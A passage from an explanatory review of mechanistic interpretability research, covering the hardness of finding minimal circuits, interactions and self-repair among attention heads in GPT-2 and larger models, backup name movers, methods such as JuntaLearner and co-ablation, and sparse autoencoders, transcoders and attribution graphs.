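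An easier problem is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, one that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. A simple method is to remove neurons one by one until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal still reproduces the output, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. This takes at most one test per neuron, but the circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons.

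Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is suited to this easier problem. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. This would help explain why its circuits can include unnecessary parts, fail on new inputs and vary so much between tasks and settings.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that finding a small circuit in a particular trained model is hard. Training might produce networks with a convenient structure, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests it doesn't. The proofs also concern individual neurons in perceptrons, so they are more relevant to neuron-level searches in transformers, whose MLP layers are perceptrons, than to a search over a thousand attention heads. Finally, the proofs require the circuit to reproduce the output exactly, whereas researchers usually accept one that keeps most of the logit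 difference. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing an approximate output would make the problem easier.

Some of the hard problems may also be manageable in practice. Researchers can efficiently translate the single-input versions into satisfiability problems, which have good general-purpose solvers. If a chosen group of neurons is small, they can also check whether any combination of neurons within it can change the output.

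In practice, a researcher who finds a circuit in a large model can't assume it is the smallest one, and no fast method is likely to guarantee that it is. Even exact patching gives only the correct effect of each candidate alone, so the researcher still has to decide which set to keep.

### Results from larger models

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues made an early attempt to find circuits in a large model in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), using DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. Activation patching still worked at that size and helped them identify a small set of heads and MLP layers that directly affect the output. Explaining what these parts do was harder. Some heads seemed to pick out the right letter partly by its position in the list of options,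 but this explained only part of their behaviour when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report a more hopeful result in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia, a family of models each saved at 154 points in training. Their four tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, matching a verb to its subject and choosing "he" or "she" for a named person. In models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they scored the edges with EAP-IG because exact patching would have been too slow for so many models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance using no more than 5% of its edges.

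Models of different sizes learned each task, and developed the relevant types of head, after seeing similar amounts of text. Name movers, for example, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned IOI. Heads sometimes took over from one another later in training, but the overall algorithm for IOI stayed the same and was similar in small and large models. This is good evidence that researchers can use a circuit from a small model to work out what to look for in a larger one.

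The details carry over less well. Larger models had larger circuits, and the heads that lower the right name's logit in GPT-2 small have counterparts in Pythia that lower the wrong name's logit, which helps with the task. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that even small models can do, so their findings may not extend to abilities that only large models have. They tested the behaviour of Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters but did not look for circuits in them because of the cost.

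Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, claim to have gone much further, extracting circuits from Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first train auxiliary models that re-express the activity of the MLP layers as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then use gradients to estimate how strongly the features affect one another, group related features, and use another neural network to predict which groups belong to the circuit. Finally, they drop the features that make little difference when ablated.

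The main test was addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model has 347 features and 8,923 edges, and reportedly keeps 82% of the model's accuracy, compared with 87% for the circuit in the 7-billion-parameter model. Uddin and colleagues count a circuit as sufficient only if it keeps more than 90%, and none of their circuits in models above 1.4 billion parameters meets that threshold on any task.

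The verification has other weaknesses, some of them acknowledged in the paper. The circuits leave out attention heads, so they can't show how information moves between positions. The auxiliary models miss 15 to 20% of the variation in the activity they re-express. Ablation is used both to choose the features and to validate the result. The paper also gives accuracy only as a fraction of the full model's, without saying how often the full model gets the sums right, so it is hard to tell how much behaviour there was to preserve.

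For one of its comparisons, the paper reports an "exhaustive" search on GPT-2 small that took four hours and returned a circuit of 47 features. This is difficult to accept as described, because testing every subset of just those 47 features would take about 140 trillion runs. The problem matters for the larger models too, because the network that guides the search must be trained on known circuits, and exhaustive search on small models is one of the two proposed sources.

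The evidence for these circuits is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues also worked out what most of the parts do. Uddin and colleagues concede that a circuit with hundreds of features and thousands of edges may be too large for a person to interpret.

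## How components interact and hide each other's effects

A search that scores components one at a time assumes that a set's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. This assumption can fail with only two components. Suppose the output depends only on components A and B, and is 1 when the model performs a behaviour and 0 when it doesn't.

Suppose a behaviour can depend on two components, A and B, and an ablation has an effect of 1 if it stops the behaviour and 0 if it changes nothing. If either component is enough, ablating just one has an effect of 0 because the other still produces the behaviour, but ablating both has an effect of 1. If the behaviour needs both, ablating either one has an effect of 1, and ablating both still has an effect of only 1, half the sum of the individual effects. A search based on individual ablations would discard both components in the first case and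 count the same effect twice in the second.

### Two effects of the same component

Restoration effects follow the opposite pattern. In the counterfactual run, neither A nor B has its original value. Restoring A alone brings the behaviour back if either component is enough, but does nothing if the behaviour needs both.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, connect the two measurements through causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. Its name for the removal effect is the natural indirect effect (NIE), and its name for the restoration effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE). (Some authors use NIE for the restoration effect.) Both come from the same four runs of the model, with Y as the output measure, such as the logit difference:

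NIE = Y(original prompt) − Y(original prompt, component at its counterfactual value)

PIE = Y(counterfactual prompt, component at its original value) − Y(counterfactual prompt)

The difference between NIE and PIE is the interaction, INT, so NIE = PIE + INT. It measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model processes the original prompt instead of the counterfactual one. A negative interaction means the rest of the model makes the component matter less. Epidemiologists use the same quantity. In one study they cite, drinking alcohol was associated with more *Helicobacter pylori* infection in younger people and less in older people, so the sign of alcohol's effect depended on age.

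| How A and B combine | Removal effect of each | Restoration effect of each | Interaction of each | Effect of ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Only in the last row do the individual effects add up to the joint effect.

Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream carries information around every component. Patching a head replaces its output with the one it produced on another prompt, but everything else in the stream still comes from the original prompt. Later layers respond to this mixture, and they are nonlinear, so no general rule divides their response between the head and the rest of the stream.

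### From single components to sets

Circuit studies usually score components singly and then keep or ablate them in groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a group is the sum of its members' removal effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. For a pair, the cross-interaction is whatever the individual effects leave unexplained:

cross-interaction(A, B) = effect of ablating both − NIE(A) − NIE(B)

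In the first example this is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, and in the second it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. It also equals the change in A's removal effect once B is ablated. The signs are the reverse of those in the table because the comparison runs the other way, from an intact partner to an ablated one. Two components that back each other up therefore have negative interactions with the rest of the model and a positive cross-interaction with each other.

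Three components form three pairs and one triple. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form about 67 million groups of two or more, any of which could have its own cross-interaction. Researchers who don't yet know which heads belong to the circuit have to consider groups from the whole model.

| Groups to test | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Llama-3.1 8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 1,024 |
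| Pairs | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| Triples | 487,344 | 178,433,024 |

At the speed of the earlier head-by-head search on Llama, testing every pair of heads would take about 34 days, and testing every triple would take about 32 years. Testing only pairs can miss interactions among larger groups. For example, head L11H2 in GPT-2 small (head 2 of layer 11, counting from zero) has a cross-interaction of only +0.008 with the main name mover head, but +0.596 with the three name movers together.

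### Why similar prompts hide the problem

Interactions are not equally large everywhere. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that an interaction can be no larger than the product of three quantities:

- how far the change of prompt moves the component's output
- how far it moves everything that bypasses the component
- how sharply the response of the later layers curves in the region between the four runs

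Curvature here means the largest second derivative in any direction. If the later layers respond linearly, contributions add and the interaction is zero, however different the prompts are. If the prompts are nearly identical, both distances are small and so is their product. With constant curvature, halving both distances cuts the interaction to a quarter, while an ordinary linear effect only halves.

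The size of the interactions determines whether removal and restoration effects rank the heads the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects exactly for every head, then compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task and change of prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
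| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small differ only in the counterfactual, yet one shows near agreement and the other only a loose relationship. The counterfactual also explains an early result by Vig and colleagues, who used prompts that differed by a single pronoun. In 2020 they found the two effects nearly equal and assumed there was no interaction. Interactions also nearly vanish in most models that researchers compile from a known program, so such models are a poor guide to how components interact.

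Using very similar prompts makes interactions small without making the scores more informative. When the counterfactual swaps the names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by removal effect, not even L5H5, which ranks second when the counterfactual uses unrelated names. These heads contribute almost entirely through interactions, so a prompt pair that suppresses interactions also hides the heads.

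### Interactions in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is useful for studying individual interactions because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what most of its heads do, partly by ablating them in groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs. The counterfactual prompt in each pair keeps the sentence but replaces all the names with unrelated ones, none of which repeat. All values are changes in the logit difference.

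| Head | Role | Restoration effect | Removal effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest restoration effect in the model but ranks 12th by removal effect. L9H6 falls from second to 142nd out of 144 heads, and ablating it alone slightly improves the model's answers. Ranking heads by removal effect alone would miss that these two are among the main heads writing the answer.

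The induction and S-inhibition heads have the opposite problem. They help reduce the name movers' attention to "John", which is useful only if the prompt contains "Mary" and "John". The counterfactual prompt contains neither name, so restoring these heads has almost no effect. The 26 heads with the largest restoration effects include only one of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads.

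These are averages, and the restoration effect varies a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average.

Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by about 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit heads alone had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd sentences can't explain the result.

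The other 118 heads account for the gap. When the circuit is intact, ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. When the circuit is already ablated, ablating them raises it by 1.08, so they push the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52, larger in magnitude than the effect of the 118 heads on their own. Any measure of how much those heads contribute needs to specify the state of the circuit.

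### Self-repair

One common source of interactions is self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues first found it in the IOI circuit's backup heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it on factual questions, where ablating one attention layer led another to compensate. They were surprised to find it in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the token currently ranked highest.

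In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual heads on ordinary text. They compared each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit, excluding anything that passes through later components, with the change in that logit after ablating the head. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit was higher without the head.

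Part of the explanation is almost mechanical. Layer normalisation divides the final stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. A head's output usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller, and everything left gets scaled up. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the change in a logit when nothing else responds is:

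change = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 without any change in the other heads or neurons. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. The rescaling effect should be smaller in studies that use the logit difference, because it adds 2% of the difference between two logits, and that difference is usually much smaller than either logit.

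Erasure is another cause of self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often account for much of the erasure, but the neurons differ between prompts. In the case they examined most closely, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens. Attention heads can also erase earlier contributions. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to the two negative name movers, which lower the logits of names that earlier heads are already predicting. When the name movers are ablated, the negative name movers have less to suppress.

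Self-repair isn't always redundancy that training put there, since neither rescaling nor erasure requires a spare component waiting to take over. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some of it may be a side effect of giving the model activations it would never produce itself. They also discuss the possibility that many layers can perform the same task, and that a later layer does so only if its input indicates that the task is unfinished. In support of this, the backup name movers move names in other text, and they start doing so in the IOI task when given the stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous token and induction heads don't seem to have substitutes.

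Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair won't often change which components a circuit search selects, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. That seems reasonable for general text, but they add that repair can be complete on a narrow task, and most circuit studies use narrow tasks. L9H9's fall from first to 12th place would matter in a circuit search.

### Which backup heads are backups

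Only four of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backup name movers behaved much like name movers. If those four compensate for the loss of the name movers, removing them should have a larger effect once the name movers are gone.

L10H10, L10H1, L9H0 and L10H6 all have negative interactions with the rest of the model, which looks like redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the name movers account for this. The removal effects of the first three heads changed by only −0.015, +0.017 and +0.009, so the name movers alone can't be the explanation for those heads. The removal effect of L10H6 increased by a modest 0.097.

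The clearest backups are heads that behave less like name movers. L10H2 attends equally to both names, and its removal effect grows from +0.05 to +0.31. L11H2 normally favours the wrong name, but its removal effect goes from −0.36 to +0.24, so it ends up helping. These two heads account for about four fifths of the increase across the eight heads.

This means that the "backup" label covered a group with mixed behaviour, and later studies have treated that label as the right answer when testing their methods. It doesn't show that Wang and colleagues measured anything incorrectly, because the two studies used different methods. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects and replaced activations with averages, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects and replaced activations with values from counterfactual prompts.

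### Sorting connections into gates

One response to these problems is to use removal and restoration together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate, each with several edges leading into the same component. An AND gate requires all of its edges, an OR gate requires only one, and in an ADDER gate each edge contributes separately.

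Removal finds complete AND gates, because cutting any one edge has an effect, but it doesn't find complete OR gates. A method that scores edges separately misses every edge of an OR gate. A greedy method such as ACDC keeps only the last edge it tests, because cutting the earlier ones changes nothing. The edge it keeps therefore depends on the order of testing, which helps explain why ACDC can return different circuits for the same task. Restoration finds complete OR gates but misses some or all of each AND gate.

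Chen and colleagues therefore run an existing search in both directions and compare the two circuits:

1. Edges that appear only in the removal circuit belong to AND gates.
2. Edges that appear only in the restoration circuit belong to OR gates.
3. Edges that appear in both belong to ADDER gates.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks. Ablating the combined circuit damaged performance more than ablating a removal-only circuit of the same size, as expected if removal-only circuits leave out alternatives. The combined circuits were also more stable. On the IOI task, when a mask-learning method searched for 1,000-edge circuits from different random starts, the combined circuits differed from each other by about 90 fewer edges on average than the removal-only circuits did. Edges in the same OR gate almost always came from heads that Wang and colleagues had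 given the same function, while AND gates tended to join heads with different functions.

The combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour on their own, and Chen and colleagues describe the contribution as mainly theoretical. The sorting also depends on how many edges each search keeps. If the removal circuit is much larger than the restoration circuit, some ADDER edges will end up in the AND group because the restoration search stopped earlier. Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits the same size, which limits the misalignment but doesn't guarantee correct labels.

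Three gate types may be too few to describe how components interact. S-inhibition heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, which would suggest an AND relationship. Ablating an S-inhibition head does make the upstream induction heads matter less, as expected for an AND gate, but it also makes the negative name movers less harmful. For example, ablating the S-inhibition head L8H6 changes the effect of removing L10H7, a negative name mover, from −1.25 to −0.62. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that only the relationship with the induction heads fits the AND/OR description.

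### Ablating the known heads first

Researchers who already know some important heads can ask a narrower question: which other heads become important when those are gone? Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a score. For each candidate, they measure how far ablating it shifts the model's output, first with the known heads intact and then with them ablated. The score is the growth between the two:

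score = (size of effect with known heads ablated) − (size of effect with known heads intact)

Subtracting the second term matters because a head that is always important would otherwise look like a backup.

Measuring components one at a time on the intact model can't always identify a backup, a component that takes over when others stop working. Suppose the contribution to the output is q + (1 − q) × b, where q is 1 while the known heads work and 0 once they are ablated, and b is the backup's activation. When q is 1, the contribution is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero, just as for an irrelevant component. When q is 0, the contribution is b. This proof doesn't cover restoration effects, which are measured starting from the counterfactual run, where q may already be 0.

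The growth also combines a candidate's cross-interactions with every subset of the known heads, so researchers don't have to measure each interaction separately. Scoring n candidates takes 2n + 2 runs per prompt. On Llama-3.1 8B, Gong and colleagues scored all the heads in six minutes with 48 prompts.

They tested the score by ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small and checking whether the eight labelled backups ranked near the top. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. The new score reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best gradient-based method on the intact model and 0.758 for effects measured only after the ablation. Ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are ablated.

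Four of the top eight heads were labelled backups, but the top eight do contribute to the repair. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the top eight at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. It fell by a further 0.57 when they held the eight labelled backups fixed instead.

The high score needs some caution, though, because it measures agreement with Wang and colleagues' labels, and several of the labelled heads barely respond in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests. A much simpler method, which looks for heads whose output sizes rise and fall with those of the name movers, scored 0.93 without ablating anything, although its top heads were a worse match for the labelled backups when ablated. Outside the labelled backups, Gong and colleagues compared their scores with direct measurements of repair in 12 further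 tests on several kinds of head. The rank correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. They also used the score to fill in missing induction heads in eight other models. It beat random choices in all eight, but taking the next strongest induction heads worked as well or better in three.

Co-ablation also needs a known set of heads to start from. In a large model that nobody has studied, choosing that set is most of the problem, and measuring the effects of removing heads may not identify the right ones.

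### Learning from sets with JuntaLearner

JuntaLearner, introduced by Vaidyanathan and colleagues in *Slaying the Hydra*, needs no starting set. It tests groups of heads and learns which heads tend to belong to groups with large joint effects.

It also borrows an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway. If one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. Facts held fixed in this way are called witnesses. In a transformer, the witnesses are components downstream of the ablated group, which the researcher pins to their original values so that they can't compensate for the ablation. In the IOI circuit, adding witnesses changes the group effect of the labelled backups from 0.74 to 0.60 and that of the name movers from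 0.14 to 1.16, so the name movers then have the larger effect.

Training goes through these steps:

1. Give every head a score of zero, and choose a group size k.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the k highest. The noise gives lower-scoring heads a chance. Repeat this to get several groups.
3. If using witnesses, choose some components downstream of each group and pin them to their original values.
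4. Patch each group with counterfactual values on a batch of prompt pairs, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears.
5. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make the effect larger, treating the all-or-nothing selection as if it were gradual.
6. Once the top heads stop changing, or the steps for that size run out, move to a smaller k and continue.

For Llama-3.1 8B, the default group sizes are 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7. The large groups can reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together, and the smaller ones help separate the useful heads from the rest. The final ranking comes from the gradients recorded throughout training, with a limit on how much any one step can count. Ranking heads by their scores would be less reliable because the training algorithm rescales each head's updates, which removes information about how large its effects were.

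Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on the same 15 model-task combinations as the other rankings. The combinations pair three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1 8B) with five tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and tracking which object is in which box). Necessity is the ablation score from the earlier comparison, and the last column subtracts the damage to other tasks. All the averages again give more weight to small circuits.

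| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Necessity minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

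With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beats exact patching, which ignores interactions between heads. The tuned version does better, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings from 24 to 76 configurations for each combination of model and task, using the same measures they report in the table, so some of its lead probably comes from that selection. On GPT-2 small, the untuned version, exact patching and edge attribution patching scored within a few hundredths of one another on nearly every test. JuntaLearner's advantage over gradient-based methods is clearer, especially on Llama.

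Witnesses contribute little to these results, and none of the three default settings uses them. Pinning every eligible component lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it reduced damage to other tasks but worsened the other two measures. Gradually reducing the group size helped on all three models, compared with training on one head at a time. This comparison is better evidence that joint effects matter than the comparison with exact patching, because the training method is otherwise the same.

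JuntaLearner's other advantage is speed on large models. Its running time depends on the number of training steps, groups and prompts, but not on the number of heads, which is why it was faster than exact patching only on Llama. In principle it could search hundreds of thousands of neurons in the same time per step, but the main experiments cover only attention heads, and a larger pool might need more steps.

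JuntaLearner still outputs a single ranking. It can place two heads near the top because they have a large effect together, but the ranking doesn't show that they depend on each other or whether one backs up the other. Which ranking does best also depends on the measure. Matryoshka Attribution, whose training objective resembles faithfulness, beat JuntaLearner's default on faithfulness in eight of the 15 combinations, while JuntaLearner won on necessity in twelve.

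### Whether to remove interactions or report them

Most of these methods treat interactions as an obstacle to a correct score. The restoration effect removes them to measure what one component does by itself, so it misses heads like L5H5, whose whole contribution depends on other heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that no change of estimator or component avoids this kind of failure, and that only a full search over combinations could guarantee control of every interaction.

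One proposal is to report interactions as results, as some epidemiologists do. A large interaction for one head is a sign that its effect depends on the choice of prompts. A cross-interaction between two heads can show how they work together. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head, as expected if the S-inhibition head depends on information from the other head.

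The approach can also correct an existing explanation. In the Greater-Than task, earlier researchers described the first MLP layers of GPT-2 small largely as a chain. Ablating MLP 1 reduces performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 reduces it by 0.517, but ablating both reduces it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate reductions. The two layers partly compensate for each other, which individual scores would not show.

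There is still a good case for removing some interactions. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation fixed during an ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream most. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, their score for finding the labelled backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling by the normalisation seems to add interactions that reveal little about which heads work together.

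For the rest, reporting looks better, but the numbers will be harder to interpret in other models. They are easy to interpret in the IOI circuit because its heads fall into groups with distinct roles, and Wang and colleagues had independently identified those groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that if several functions are spread over the same components, the interactions will mix those functions too.

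Measuring every head's interaction with the rest of the model takes only about twice as many runs as measuring removal effects alone. Testing all 325 pairs in a circuit of 26 heads would take about half an hour on Llama-3.1 8B at the speed of the exact search. However, these pairs include only heads that the search has already found, so a backup that it missed would stay hidden.

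## Which parts of a model a circuit should be made of

The parts a search can choose from limit what the circuit can show. If an attention head does two unrelated jobs, a circuit made of heads must include both jobs or neither, even if only one matters for the task. Smaller units allow more detailed explanations, but the smallest parts of a transformer don't always correspond to anything a person would recognise.

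### Superposition

Neurons are the natural choice for a smaller unit, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, one for each concept.

Suppose a model has two dimensions for three concepts. It could represent cats as (1, 0), taxes as (−0.5, 0.87) and rain as (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. A later layer can check for a concept by taking the dot product of the current vector with that concept's direction and setting negative results to zero.

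| Concepts present | Vector | Reading for cats | Reading for taxes | Reading for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats and taxes | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but it makes individual dimensions poor units for a circuit. The first dimension is 1 for cats and −0.5 for both taxes and rain, so it has no single meaning. Setting it to zero removes cats completely, but also lowers the reading for taxes or rain, when either occurs alone, from 1 to 0.75. The three directions are better units here. Researchers call a direction that stands for one concept a feature, and they usually have to train an auxiliary model to find one.

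Real models are under strong pressure to use superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the stream has to carry all their outputs. The stream's individual dimensions have no special status, because rotating the stream and all the matrices that read from or write to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons are different, since the activation function acts on each one separately.

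### Whole heads and MLP layers

Attention heads and MLP layers are already parts of the architecture, so identifying them requires no auxiliary model. There are also few enough for a person to study individually, as Wang and colleagues did for the IOI task.

MLP layers are much less informative as nodes than attention heads. When Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find circuits in two versions of Gemma 2 2B, MLP layers made up 93.5% of the components in one model's circuits and 98.5% in the other's. Each model has only 26 MLP layers, each with thousands of neurons, so these circuits show little more than that the MLP layers matter. Li and Subramani also found that circuits of heads and MLP layers recur across prompts but differ little between tasks, while neuron circuits differ more between tasks but recur less across prompts.

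### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that represents a model's activations as features. An encoder turns the activation vector into a longer list of numbers, one per feature, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds the results to reconstruct the original vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. In the earlier example, an ideal SAE would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into 0 for cats, 1 for taxes and 0 for rain.

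In 2024, Marks and colleagues built circuits out of SAE features, which were easier to interpret than neurons. But according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), these circuits needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain the model's behaviour.

SAEs also never reconstruct activations perfectly. Whatever an SAE misses goes into an error term that nobody can interpret, but the model's output may still depend on it. And an SAE only describes what the model represents at one point. SAEs on either side of an MLP layer show which features go in and which come out, but not how the layer computes one set from the other.

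### Transcoders

A transcoder addresses this last problem by predicting the MLP layer's output from its input, with sparse features in between, so each feature stands for a step in the computation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders preserve more of a model's behaviour than SAEs and have more interpretable features. However, they are just as prone as SAEs to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For example, a feature for US cities might not activate for New York because New York has its own feature.

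Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

predicted output of layer n = sum, over every layer k up to n, of (decoder from k to n) × (features at k)

Cross-layer transcoders shorten circuits when a model strengthens the same information repeatedly. In the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes.

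### An attribution graph, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues use the transcoder to draw an attribution graph, which traces how a model arrived at its output on one prompt:

1. Replace the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's prediction. The result is the replacement model. Its attention heads still work normally.
2. Run the original model on the chosen prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors. Fix both in the replacement model. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
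3. Draw a node for each active feature, each input token, each likely output token and each of the added differences, which are called error nodes. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so the graph can't explain them.
4. Calculate the edges. With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, each edge is the source's activation multiplied by a constant weight. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the next feature's input, and that input is the sum of all such contributions.
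5. Prune the graph. Estimate each node's influence on the output along every path, keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total, then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.
6. Label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group those with similar roles by hand. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.
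7. Suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the model's Dallas features weakened its Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged. Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento". This swap is good evidence for the intermediate step because it changed the answer of the original model,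 not just the replacement model.

### How well the graphs match the model

The exact match in step 2 is not evidence that the features are right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error nodes contain whatever the transcoder fails to capture, so even a useless transcoder would give an exact match.

A harder test is to run the replacement model from step 1 without corrections. Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. They left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

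The transcoder's reconstruction error averaged about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active.

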